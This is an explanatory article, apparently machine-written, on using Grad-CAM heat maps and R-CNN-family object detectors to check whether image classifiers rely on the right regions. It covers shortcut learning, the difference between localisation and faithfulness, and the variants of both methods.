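# Grad-CAM and R-CNN as checks that an image classifier attends to the right regions

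## What does it mean to check where a classifier looks?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Most classifiers are neural networks. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match the given ones. The engineers then count how often the network is right on new pictures. Two networks can be right equally often even if one depends on the animal and the other on something that tends to appear in the same photographs.

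Two tools from computer vision help to tell these cases apart. Grad-CAM takes a trained classifier and a picture and produces a heat map, which colours the places that the method ranks as important for the label. R-CNN and its successors are object detectors, which draw a rectangle round each object they find and name it. If the hot part of the map sits inside the rectangle round the husky, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the classifier recognised the husky.

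Here, a classifier "looks at" or attends to a region if its output depends on what the region contains. "Looks" is a figure of speech, since the classifier receives all the pixels at once.

### One picture, followed through a network

Grad-CAM is used with convolutional networks. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across every neighbourhood of the image. For example, a picture five pixels wide and five high, where 0 is black and 1 is white, might contain a short upright line and a stray white speck in the bottom right corner. The network has to detect upright lines.

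```
picture         kernel         feature map

0 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0      -1  1 -1          2 0 0
0 1 0 0 0      -1  1 -1          3 0 0
0 1 0 0 0      -1  1 -1          2 0 0
0 0 0 0 1
```

At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by the kernel's nine weights and adds up the results. When the kernel is centered on the line, the sum is 3. One step up or down, the kernel covers only two of the line's pixels and the sum is 2. If the line falls under one of the −1 columns, the sum is negative, and the network replaces negative sums with zero (an operation called ReLU). The nine results form a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one pattern is present at each place. In a real network, training produces many kernels. ResNet-18, a fairly small network by current standards, ends with 512 feature maps.

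The feature map keeps the layout of the picture, so high numbers on its left come from something on the picture's left. Without this match, a heat map made from the feature map could not be laid over the picture. Older networks that take the pixels as one long list don't keep the layout. Dive into Deep Learning points out that these networks would reach the same accuracy if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

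Each cell of this feature map depends on a block of three by three pixels, its *receptive field*. Sliding a second kernel of the same size over the feature map produces a single cell that depends on all 25 pixels. More layers and coarser steps between cells make the field grow quickly. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) reports receptive fields 212 pixels across for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. Photographs commonly enter these networks at 224 pixels a side. ResNet-50's last feature map has one cell for every 32 pixels along each side, making seven by seven cells, and each can in principle depend on the whole photograph.

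Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence on a cell falls off from the centre of the cell's receptive field roughly along a bell curve, because central pixels reach the cell by many more paths. In a network they trained on street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, but the part with any real influence was only about 150 pixels across. A cell's position is therefore a fair but not certain guide to where its information came from.

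The last step reduces the feature maps to one number per class, the *class score*. If the toy network just adds the nine cells, its score for "upright line" is 7. Real networks then convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but explanation methods often use the scores themselves. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score because the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall.

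If we brighten the middle pixel of the line by 0.1, three cells of the feature map each rise by 0.1, and the score goes from 7 to 7.3. The score changes three times as much as the pixel, so the *gradient* of the score at that pixel is 3. The gradient is −3 at the black pixel just to the left, since filling it in would spoil the line. It is 0 at the speck in the corner because the only kernel position that covers the speck gives a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero.

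Gradients turn into a heat map with very little extra work. Close to a given picture, Simonyan and colleagues reasoned, even a complicated network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of pixels,

S(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where I is the list of pixel values, S the class score, b a constant and w the list of gradients. A large entry in w, positive or negative, marks a pixel that matters, so they coloured each pixel by the size of its entry. On the toy picture this would light up the three left-hand columns, most strongly in the middle row, and leave the speck's corner blank. Grad-CAM also starts from gradients, but takes them at the cells of a feature map instead of at the pixels.

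### The husky in the snow

If every training picture with an upright line had also had the speck, and no other picture had, a network could have got every training label right by reading the corner pixel and ignoring the line. It would also have passed any test on pictures from the same collection. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, is called a *shortcut*. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stress that ordinary test sets cannot expose a shortcut, because they contain the same accidental patterns as the training set. A network that relies on a shortcut can fail on new pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

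The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

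The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice, although the story is often retold as an accidental flaw that an explanation revealed. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After they had seen LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each photograph that mattered to the classifier, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it. Unlike Grad-CAM, LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture, so the result supports using explanations to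 check classifiers in general, not Grad-CAM in particular.

### Three inferences in a row

Someone who sees a heat map on a dog and concludes that the classifier recognises dogs has made three inferences:

1. The heat map shows what the network used.
2. What the network used lies in the right region.
3. Using that region means using the right evidence.

Any of them can fail while the other two hold.

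A heat map can highlight the wrong part of an image. Grad-CAM builds its map from the cells of a feature map and places colour at each cell's position, even if the pixels that most affected the cell's value are elsewhere in its receptive field. A highlighted cell over the husky's back, for example, may get its value partly from the snow behind the husky.

Even when the map is accurate, the classifier may be relying on the wrong region. The check is meant to catch this failure. In the husky classifier's case, the heat map highlights the snow but the box surrounds the dog, so the mismatch is easy to see.

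The inference from region to evidence is the easiest to overlook, because the heat map looks fine even when the inference fails. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat with the texture of elephant skin in place of its fur. People see a cat, but standard networks classify the image as an elephant because they rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The elephant skin lies entirely within the cat's outline, so an accurate heat map would fall on the animal and closely match a box drawn around it. On ordinary photographs, the same reliance on texture usually produces the right label too, because cats have cat fur. Neither the accuracy nor the overlap with the box would then show that the network had learned the texture of fur but very little else about cats.

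### Localisation and faithfulness

Two properties of a heat map are easy to confuse. *Localisation* is how well the map agrees with a *reference region*, the box or outline that marks the relevant object. *Faithfulness* is how well the map agrees with what the network's output depends on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) judge faithfulness by changing the regions that the map ranks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Painting a region black and filling it from another baseline can give different results.

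A heat map for the husky classifier that covered the snow would be faithful, because the label depends on the snow, but it would localise the dog very badly. A map that covered the dog from nose to tail would localise it almost perfectly and still be unfaithful, because swapping in a different dog in another pose would not change the label. Yet the second map is the one that would reassure a user. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives, makes the same point about the whole family: a sharp map can be unfaithful, and a faithful one can reveal an unwanted shortcut.

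*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that Birchfield had an AI model write, gives a real example similar to the map on the snow. A network was trained on small photographs of cats and automobiles, with a white square in the top left corner of every automobile picture. It labelled 98% of test pictures correctly when the square was present and 63% when it was absent. A twin network trained without the square labelled 86.5% of the clean pictures correctly. The first network's drop in accuracy shows, without any heat map, that it depended on the square. On the marked pictures, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside the square for the first network and never did for the twin.

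On the clean pictures, which had no square, Grad-CAM's hottest point still landed in that corner 92% of the time. Birchfield counts this in the method's favour because the network still relied on that spot. That is fair as a claim about the network, but a user who takes a hot region to mark evidence present in the photograph would be misled.

Poor localisation is also ambiguous. Akter and colleagues trained classifiers to name the type of tumour in brain scans. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94%, but less than 6% of the Grad-CAM heat lay inside the tumour. The classifiers may have used something else in the scan, or they may have used the tumour and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. The overlap alone is not enough to tell which, and the researchers do not claim that it is.

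Several metrics measure localisation. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. The pointing game scores a hit if the hottest pixel lies inside the reference region, and relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of all the heat that lies inside it. Their scores can differ widely. Suppose a husky fills a box of 100 by 200 pixels and all the heat lies in a patch of 50 by 60 on its face. The pointing game scores a hit and the relevance mass accuracy is 100%, but the IoU is 3,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.15. The low IoU doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier or the map is wrong, since a face may be enough to recognise a husky. Simonyan and colleagues found early on that their maps tended to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

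### What the map and the box each contribute

In this check, only the heat map depends on the classifier, because its colours are computed from the classifier's weights and feature maps. It also takes little work to produce. The method of Simonyan and colleagues needs one backward pass through the network, and no one has to draw boxes on the training pictures. But the heat map is the weaker tool for finding objects. When Simonyan and colleagues converted their maps into boxes for a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which used more than image labels.

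The box supplies the reference region. R-CNN finds it by sorting through region proposals, which are candidate rectangles that may contain an object. The check depends on the detector being a separate network with its own weights and training data. Retraining the husky classifier to ignore snow would not change the detector's box around the dog. A person could draw the same box by hand, but a detector makes this practical for thousands of pictures, though it makes some mistakes.

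Boxes also make some shortcuts hard to identify. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that explanation systems built on object detection can miss the parts of a picture that are not objects, and snow is one such part. A box around the dog can show that the husky classifier's heat lies outside it, but someone has to look at the map to see that the heat lies on snow.

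## How does Grad-CAM make its map?

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only on networks that end in a particular way, and on those networks the cells of its map add up to the class score. Grad-CAM applies nearly the same method to other networks, where the cells usually don't add up to the score.

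### CAM and the order of two sums

Many classifiers of the time, including VGG-16, ended in fully connected layers. Such a layer gives every cell of every feature map its own weight and combines them all into a list of numbers that don't correspond to locations in the image. CAM needs a network with a simpler ending, which averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer into a single number (global average pooling). One linear layer then computes a weighted sum of these averages for each class, using a separate set of weights for each.

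Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of the k-th feature map in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a map, and wₖ the weight that ties the k-th map to the chosen class. The class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

Linear layers normally add a constant as well, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy.

This formula adds over cells first and over feature maps second. It contains only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the order makes no difference, and the same score is also

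S = Σᵢⱼ [ (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ].

The square bracket now holds one number for each position on the grid, namely the part of the score that comes from that position. The CAM map is just these numbers laid out in their places:

M(i, j) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

Zhou and colleagues pool with a plain sum and so have no 1/Z, which changes the scale of the map but not its pattern.

For example, suppose a network ends in two feature maps, each two by two cells. One responds to pointed ears and the other to snow. For the class "husky", the linear layer gives the ear map a weight of 2 and the snow map a weight of −1.

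```
            ears          snow

            4  0          0  0
            0  0          0  2

average      1            0.5
weight       2            -1
```

The score for "husky" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. In the map, the top left cell gets 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 and the bottom right cell gets −1 × 2 / 4 = −0.5:

```
2    0
0   -0.5
```

The four cells add up to 1.5, the class score. The ears contributed 2 and the snow took away 0.5.

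Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map, though the feature maps are the same for every class. If "wolf" has the weights −1 and 3, its score is 0.5, and its map has −1 at the ears and 1.5 at the snow. Zhou and colleagues show this on a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

CAM's drawback is that most networks had to be changed before it could explain them. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from several networks, added a new convolutional layer, the pooling step and the linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For VGG, the share of pictures whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more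 convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. For someone who wants to check a classifier, the lost accuracy is probably a smaller problem than the fact that the map explains the rebuilt network, which may rely on different cues from the original.

### The Grad-CAM steps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes its map without modifying the network. It replaces the linear layer's weights with gradients, which exist for any network whose class score changes smoothly with its feature maps.

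The user first chooses a convolutional layer, usually the last, and a class, which can be one the network did not pick. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about pictures for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" fell on the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" on its yellow cap. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the map for "wolf" may explain the mistake.

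The picture then goes through the network once, producing the feature maps and the class score S. A backward pass computes the gradient of S at every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so this produces 100,352 gradients. The backward pass can stop at that layer rather than continue to the pixels. Grad-CAM therefore takes much less computation than methods that cover one patch of the picture at a time and rerun the network for each.

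Next, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).

A positive αₖ means that a slight rise across the whole feature map would raise the class score. Grad-CAM uses the same approximation as Simonyan and colleagues, but applies it only to the layers after the chosen one and gives each feature map a single weight.

The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

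L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) ).

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells to show only evidence for the class, and because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they left this step out, the error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the step helps to locate objects, but much weaker evidence that it makes the map faithful, since the dropped cells may also have influenced the score. A version that used the absolute size of each gradient had a slightly lower error on the same test (58.19%), although its maps looked slightly worse. Most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class, so a map that mixes classes up barely raises the error.

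Finally, the small grid has to cover the whole picture. Grad-CAM enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a blend of its nearest neighbours. Stretching a two by two map to three by three, with the corners fixed, gives

```
2  0          2    1    0
0  0    ->    1   0.5   0
              0    0    0
```

Three positions now have heat values that no cell of the original map had. At full size, the same blending produces the soft blobs familiar from Grad-CAM pictures. Their smooth edges come from the enlargement and don't trace anything the network computed.

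Programs usually also rescale the result so that the highest value gets the strongest colour, which means the picture no longer shows how high the class score was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, by changes too small to see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still fell on the dog. They count this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the dog. But a network can produce a neat map on the dog while giving "boxer" almost no probability, so anyone who uses the map as a check also needs the class score.

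### Why the two maps agree on a pooled network

On a network with CAM's special ending, Grad-CAM gives CAM's map back. The score there is S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j), so raising any one cell of the k-th feature map by a small amount raises the score by wₖ/Z times that amount. The gradient is therefore the same at every cell:

∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z.

The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so αₖ = wₖ/Z. Putting this into Grad-CAM's formula gives

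L(i, j) = ReLU( (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ) = ReLU( M(i, j) ).

In the two by two example, every cell of the ears map has the gradient 2/4 = 0.5, and every cell of the snow map has −1/4 = −0.25. These are also the averages. Multiplying and adding gives

```
0.5 × 4  0            0    0             2    0
   0     0     +      0  -0.25 × 2   =   0  -0.5
```

which is the CAM map from before, with cells that add up to 1.5. ReLU then removes the −0.5 and leaves only the top left cell:

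```
2  0
0  0
```

The remaining heat adds up to 2, which is more than the score. Nothing in the finished picture shows that snow counted against "husky".

With fully connected layers, the gradient can differ from cell to cell within one feature map. If it is 1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, the average is zero and the feature map contributes nothing to the result, even though the score was sensitive to both places. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging for this reason. Grad-CAM's weighted sum also doesn't generally add up to the class score, as it does in the special case of CAM.

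Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, describe another effect of averaging. In their made-up example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts of the objects in a picture. They are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 at active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 80 cells, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part nearly fades from the map even though each active cell affects the score equally. Several dogs in one photograph could cause the same problem if they differ in size or pose. The example depends on the gradient being zero at inactive cells. On a pooled network the gradient is the same at active and inactive cells, so the number of active cells has no effect on the weight.

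### Which layer, and how fine a grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it comes late enough to respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but still keeps the layout of the picture. Their maps got steadily worse as they tried earlier layers.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, measured how much worse the maps from earlier stages are. They trained a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and made Grad-CAM maps at the end of each of the network's five stages. An automatic threshold divided each map into object and background. The mean IoU with the true outlines was lowest at the first stage, at 10.13%, even though that stage has by far the finest grid. It rose to 10.87%, 11.68% and 14.03% at the next three stages and 25.31% at the last.

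Grad-CAM produces worse maps from early layers, likely because it has only one weight for each feature map. An early feature map that responds to edges will respond to the edges of a dog, a sofa and a window frame in the same image, and a single weight scales them all by the same amount. Later feature maps are more selective, so using a single weight is less of a problem.

Averaging over layers may be a poor choice for Grad-CAM, although PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the page of a software package with many of these methods, suggests it for users who can't decide on a layer. When Dong and colleagues added up the maps from all five stages, the mean IoU was 21.57%, lower than for the last stage alone.

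Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it uses the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a map 14 cells wide, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet-50's cells are twice as wide, so a distant husky's whole head could fit in one.

Zhou and colleagues had already found that the grid's resolution matters. GoogLeNet normally ends in a 7 by 7 grid. They removed some of its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, and the error in locating objects fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the modified network was worse at naming them. They also made other changes to the end of the network, so the finer grid may not explain all of the improvement.

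A map's coarseness can also make it hard to tell why something is missing from it. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects and show two failures. In one photograph, the map put no heat on some thin bicycles, which they attribute to its 14 by 14 grid. In another, the heat covered two people's faces but not their clothes, and they suspect that the faces were the most distinctive part. A missing region may therefore reflect either the map's resolution or what the network relied on, the same ambiguity as with the pituitary tumours.

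### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues produce a sharper map by combining Grad-CAM with an earlier method, guided backpropagation. Like the method of Simonyan and colleagues, guided backpropagation computes gradients all the way down to the pixels. But at each ReLU, it passes back only positive gradients, and only where the ReLU's output was positive. The result resembles a detailed drawing of the image, with fur, whiskers and outlines, and is nearly the same for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the drawings for "tiger cat" and "boxer" both show both animals.

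*Guided Grad-CAM* enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture and multiplies it by this drawing, pixel by pixel. The product is zero wherever the map has no heat. For "tiger cat", this removes the dog and leaves the cat with its stripes visible.

To test whether people could read these pictures, the researchers chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object and asked 43 online workers which of the two a visualisation showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the improvement is clear but the final score is modest.

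Only the Grad-CAM factor in a Guided Grad-CAM picture depends strongly on the class, and it is still coarse. The stripes come from the other factor, guided backpropagation, which would show them for "boxer" as well. A sharp picture therefore supports the claim that something in that part of the photograph raised the score for "tiger cat", but it does little to show that the stripes did. The researchers read too much into the stripes when they treat them as a sign of why the network predicted "tiger cat" and not some other cat.

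### Evidence against a class

The ordinary map discards negative cells. Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a version that keeps only those cells. It reverses the sign of every gradient before the averaging and leaves the other steps unchanged. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because it marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" highlights the dog.

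In the two by two example, the weights for "husky" become −0.5 and 0.25. The weighted sum is −2 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right, and after ReLU only the bottom right cell is left:

```
0   0
0  0.5
```

If the snow were removed, so that the 2 in the snow map became 0, the score for "husky" would rise from 1.5 to 2, which is exactly the 0.5 in the reversed map. On networks without the pooled ending, the match is only approximate, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and deleting an object is a large one.

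The reversed map can reveal shortcuts that the ordinary map misses. If a classifier treats snow as evidence against "husky", the ordinary "husky" map will leave the snow blank and may highlight only the dog. Someone who looked only at that map could conclude that the classifier ignores the background. The reversed "husky" map and the ordinary "wolf" map would both probably show the snow.

### Other ways to set the weights

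Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and multiplies each remaining one by its own coefficient before adding them up, so that small or repeated objects count for more. The formula for these coefficients is complicated but may matter little. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the coefficients for VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all the non-zero ones were close to one half. Rescaling the map removes any constant factor, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

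Lerma and Lucas checked this by dimming each photograph wherever the map had little heat and running the network on the result. The probability of the right class was typically 24% to 27% higher, in relative terms, with maps from Grad-CAM++ than with maps from plain Grad-CAM. It was 1% to 6% higher than with maps from the version that only drops negative gradients.

They also found that some programs already drop negative gradients, which can change the map, and still call the method Grad-CAM. If the snow map in the two by two example also had a 2 at the top left, plain Grad-CAM would lower that cell to 1.5, while the positive-only version would leave it at 2. Other programs take gradients of the probability instead of the class score. Captum, a library of explanation methods, keeps negative cells unless the user sets it to remove them. Two figures labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from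 different calculations, so a report of a check should include the settings.

*Score-CAM*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the picture, and bases the map's weight on the network's score for the masked picture. This measures the effect of an actual change to the input, but it requires one network run per feature map, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

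*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, gives every cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise. An edge on the dog and an edge on the sofa can then get different weights even within one feature map, which makes the fine grids of early layers usable. When Dong and colleagues combined all five stages, LayerCAM's mean IoU rose from 26.14% to 30.83%, whereas the same step made Grad-CAM worse.

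According to Eshghi and colleagues, Finer-CAM, a newer variant, explains why one class scores higher than a similar one, instead of explaining a single class's score. For a classifier that has to separate huskies from wolves, this is closer to what a user wants to know than an explanation of the husky score alone, since many features, such as fur and four legs, raise both scores.

*Eigen-CAM*, by Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation across the feature maps (their first principal component) and shows how strongly each cell expresses it. It uses neither gradients nor a class score, so the map is the same for every class.

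Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM located objects better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16, with an error of 47.67% against 56.51%, although they did not test the two methods on the same set of pictures. When they made tiny changes to photographs that caused the network to give a wrong label, Grad-CAM's maps changed, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical and remained on the object. They present this stability as a strength. It is useful for finding objects, but it is a serious weakness in a check on a classifier, because the map would look just as reassuring if the label were wrong.

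## How does R-CNN find regions, and what can its boxes say about a classifier?

We can compare a heat map with an object only if the object's location has already been marked. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced R-CNN, which finds and names objects automatically. The name stands for "regions with CNN features", where CNN means convolutional neural network. R-CNN detects objects by classifying about 2,000 overlapping rectangles cut from the picture.

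### From proposals to boxes

The rectangles, or region proposals, come from selective search, an older program that uses no information about object classes. It divides the picture into small patches of similar colour and texture, then repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbours. Each merged patch gives one rectangle. R-CNN cannot detect an object that no proposal covers. With an IoU of at least 0.5, the proposals covered about 98% of the labelled objects in PASCAL VOC and 91.6% in ImageNet's detection pictures.

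R-CNN then warps each proposal to 227 by 227 pixels, the only size its network accepts. The crop includes a border of the surroundings that is 16 pixels wide after warping and fills 26% of the network's input. For a husky in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the border takes in about 8 pixels of the photograph on the left and right and 16 above and below. Warping with this border beat the other croppings that Girshick and colleagues tried by 3 to 5 percentage points.

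The network turns each crop into a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate linear classifier for each class then computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers started with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on warped proposals, with "background" as an extra class. The further training raised accuracy by 8 points.

Many proposals cover the same dog, so R-CNN removes duplicates. For each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the best remaining box. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and one is 20 pixels further right, they share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover together. Their IoU is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove the lower-scoring one. The same rule can remove the box around one of two dogs that stand close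 together.

The last step corrects the box. From the crop's features, R-CNN predicts how far to move the centre x and how much to change the width w:

x′ = x + w · dₓ,  w′ = w · exp(d_w).

It treats the height the same way. Suppose a proposal runs from pixel 100 to pixel 200 and cuts off the husky's tail. With dₓ = 0.1 and d_w = 0.2, the centre moves from 150 to 160 and the width grows to 122, so the new box runs from 99 to 221. The crop that R-CNN scored, including its border, ended at pixel 208. R-CNN doesn't score the new box again, so the final box doesn't quite match the scored region, and its last 13 pixels had no influence on the score.

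The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision, which is the average precision for each class, averaged over all classes. For each class, the test ranks all detections by score and counts one as right if its IoU with a true box of that class passes a threshold, which is 0.5 on PASCAL VOC. Average precision is high if the right detections come early in the ranking and few objects are missed. R-CNN reached 53.7% on PASCAL VOC 2010, compared with 35.1% for an earlier method that classified the same proposals using hand-designed features. On ImageNet's 200 detection classes, it reached 31.4%, compared with 24.3% for the previous best. A larger share of R-CNN's errors were badly placed boxes than with an older type of detector, and a smaller share were confusions with the background or another class.

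### What the later versions changed

R-CNN is slow because it runs the network about 2,000 times per picture. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) runs the convolutional layers once over the whole picture. Each proposal then marks a window on the shared feature maps. The program divides the window into a fixed grid, for example seven by seven, and keeps the largest value in each cell. Further layers turn these values into class probabilities and a corrected box.

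After this change, selective search took up most of the running time. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small network that slides over the same feature maps. At each position, the network scores nine standard rectangles, in three sizes and three shapes, on whether they contain any object, and predicts a correction to each one's position and size. A picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 such rectangles. The detector removes duplicates and uses the 300 highest-scoring ones that remain.

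The three versions are easiest to compare on PASCAL VOC 2007, where the researchers tested all of them with VGG-16 and the same training pictures:

| Detector | Source of proposals | What it classifies | Mean average precision | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | selective search | a crop of the picture | 66.0% | 47 s |
| Fast R-CNN | selective search | a window on shared feature maps | 66.9% | 1.8 s |
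| Faster R-CNN | a learned network | a window on shared feature maps | 69.9% | 0.2 s |

Sharing the feature maps mostly bought speed. It also let the surroundings of a box into its class score.

*Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) added a branch that outlines each object. This required more precise alignment between the window and the feature map. Faster R-CNN rounds the window's edges to whole cells of the feature map. With cells 16 pixels apart, an edge at pixel 200 falls at cell 12.5, so rounding moves it by 8 pixels. Mask R-CNN keeps the fraction and blends the values of neighbouring cells. With cells 32 pixels apart, this raised the accuracy of the outlines from 23.6% to 30.9%.

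In the paper's main comparison with other detectors, the best Mask R-CNN model scored 39.8% for boxes and 37.1% for outlines on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. With a deeper network and other refinements, Mask R-CNN scored 47.3% and 41.8% on a different set of COCO pictures. COCO's measure averages over increasingly strict IoU thresholds, so these figures aren't comparable with those for PASCAL VOC. At a threshold of 0.5 alone, the model in the main comparison scored 62.3% for boxes.

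An outline is a better reference region than a box, since a box around a curled-up dog also contains a lot of floor. Neither marks the snow in the husky photographs as a separate region. Panoptic segmentation, which Birchfield describes as a further step, gives every pixel a class, including uncountable things such as sky and road. If it had a suitable class for snow, we could use it to measure how much of the Grad-CAM heat falls on the snow.

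Newer detectors often drop the separate proposal step. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested Faster R-CNN alongside YOLO26, RF-DETR, D-FINE and Deformable DETR. YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes directly from feature maps. The DETR family uses transformers, networks that let every part of their input exchange information with every other part. A DETR model starts with a fixed set of "object queries", lists of numbers that each gather information from the picture and may become one labelled box.

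### Three ways to use a detector as a check

The most common idea is to lay a detector's box over the classifier's heat map as the reference region. The box does not depend on the classifier, so only the heat map provides evidence about what the classifier used, and any faults in the map affect that evidence.

The detector's mistakes also affect the comparison. If the box cuts off the husky's tail, heat on the tail counts as heat on the background. If the detector misses the dog, there is no box to compare the map with. Anyone running the check on thousands of pictures should therefore count the missing boxes and inspect a sample of the rest, instead of scoring only the pictures where the detector succeeded.

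A stricter approach is to give the classifier only the detected crop. Its label then cannot depend on the values of pixels outside the crop, and no heat map is needed to show this. But cropping also changes the classifier's task. If a classifier trained on whole photographs calls a husky a wolf in the full picture and a husky in the crop, the surroundings may have misled it, or the dog's larger size in the crop may have helped. Filling the surroundings with a neutral colour while keeping the dog at its original size would help separate these explanations, although the fill can have effects of its own.

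A crop also contains background. Girshick and colleagues measured how useful this background is when they adapted R-CNN to label irregular regions of a picture. Features from the whole rectangle around a region gave an accuracy of 43.0%, features from the region alone, with the rest of the rectangle blanked out, gave 43.7%, and both sets together gave 47.9%. They conclude that the context in the rectangle is highly informative even when the network also has the object's own pixels. Some of the gain may come from having twice as many features, but the result is a good reason not to treat a crop as containing only the object, since a husky classifier could still use the snow between the dog's legs.

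The guarantee is weaker if the classifier receives a detector's features instead of the cropped pixels, because those features may contain information from outside the box. Some question-answering models use features from Faster R-CNN in this way.

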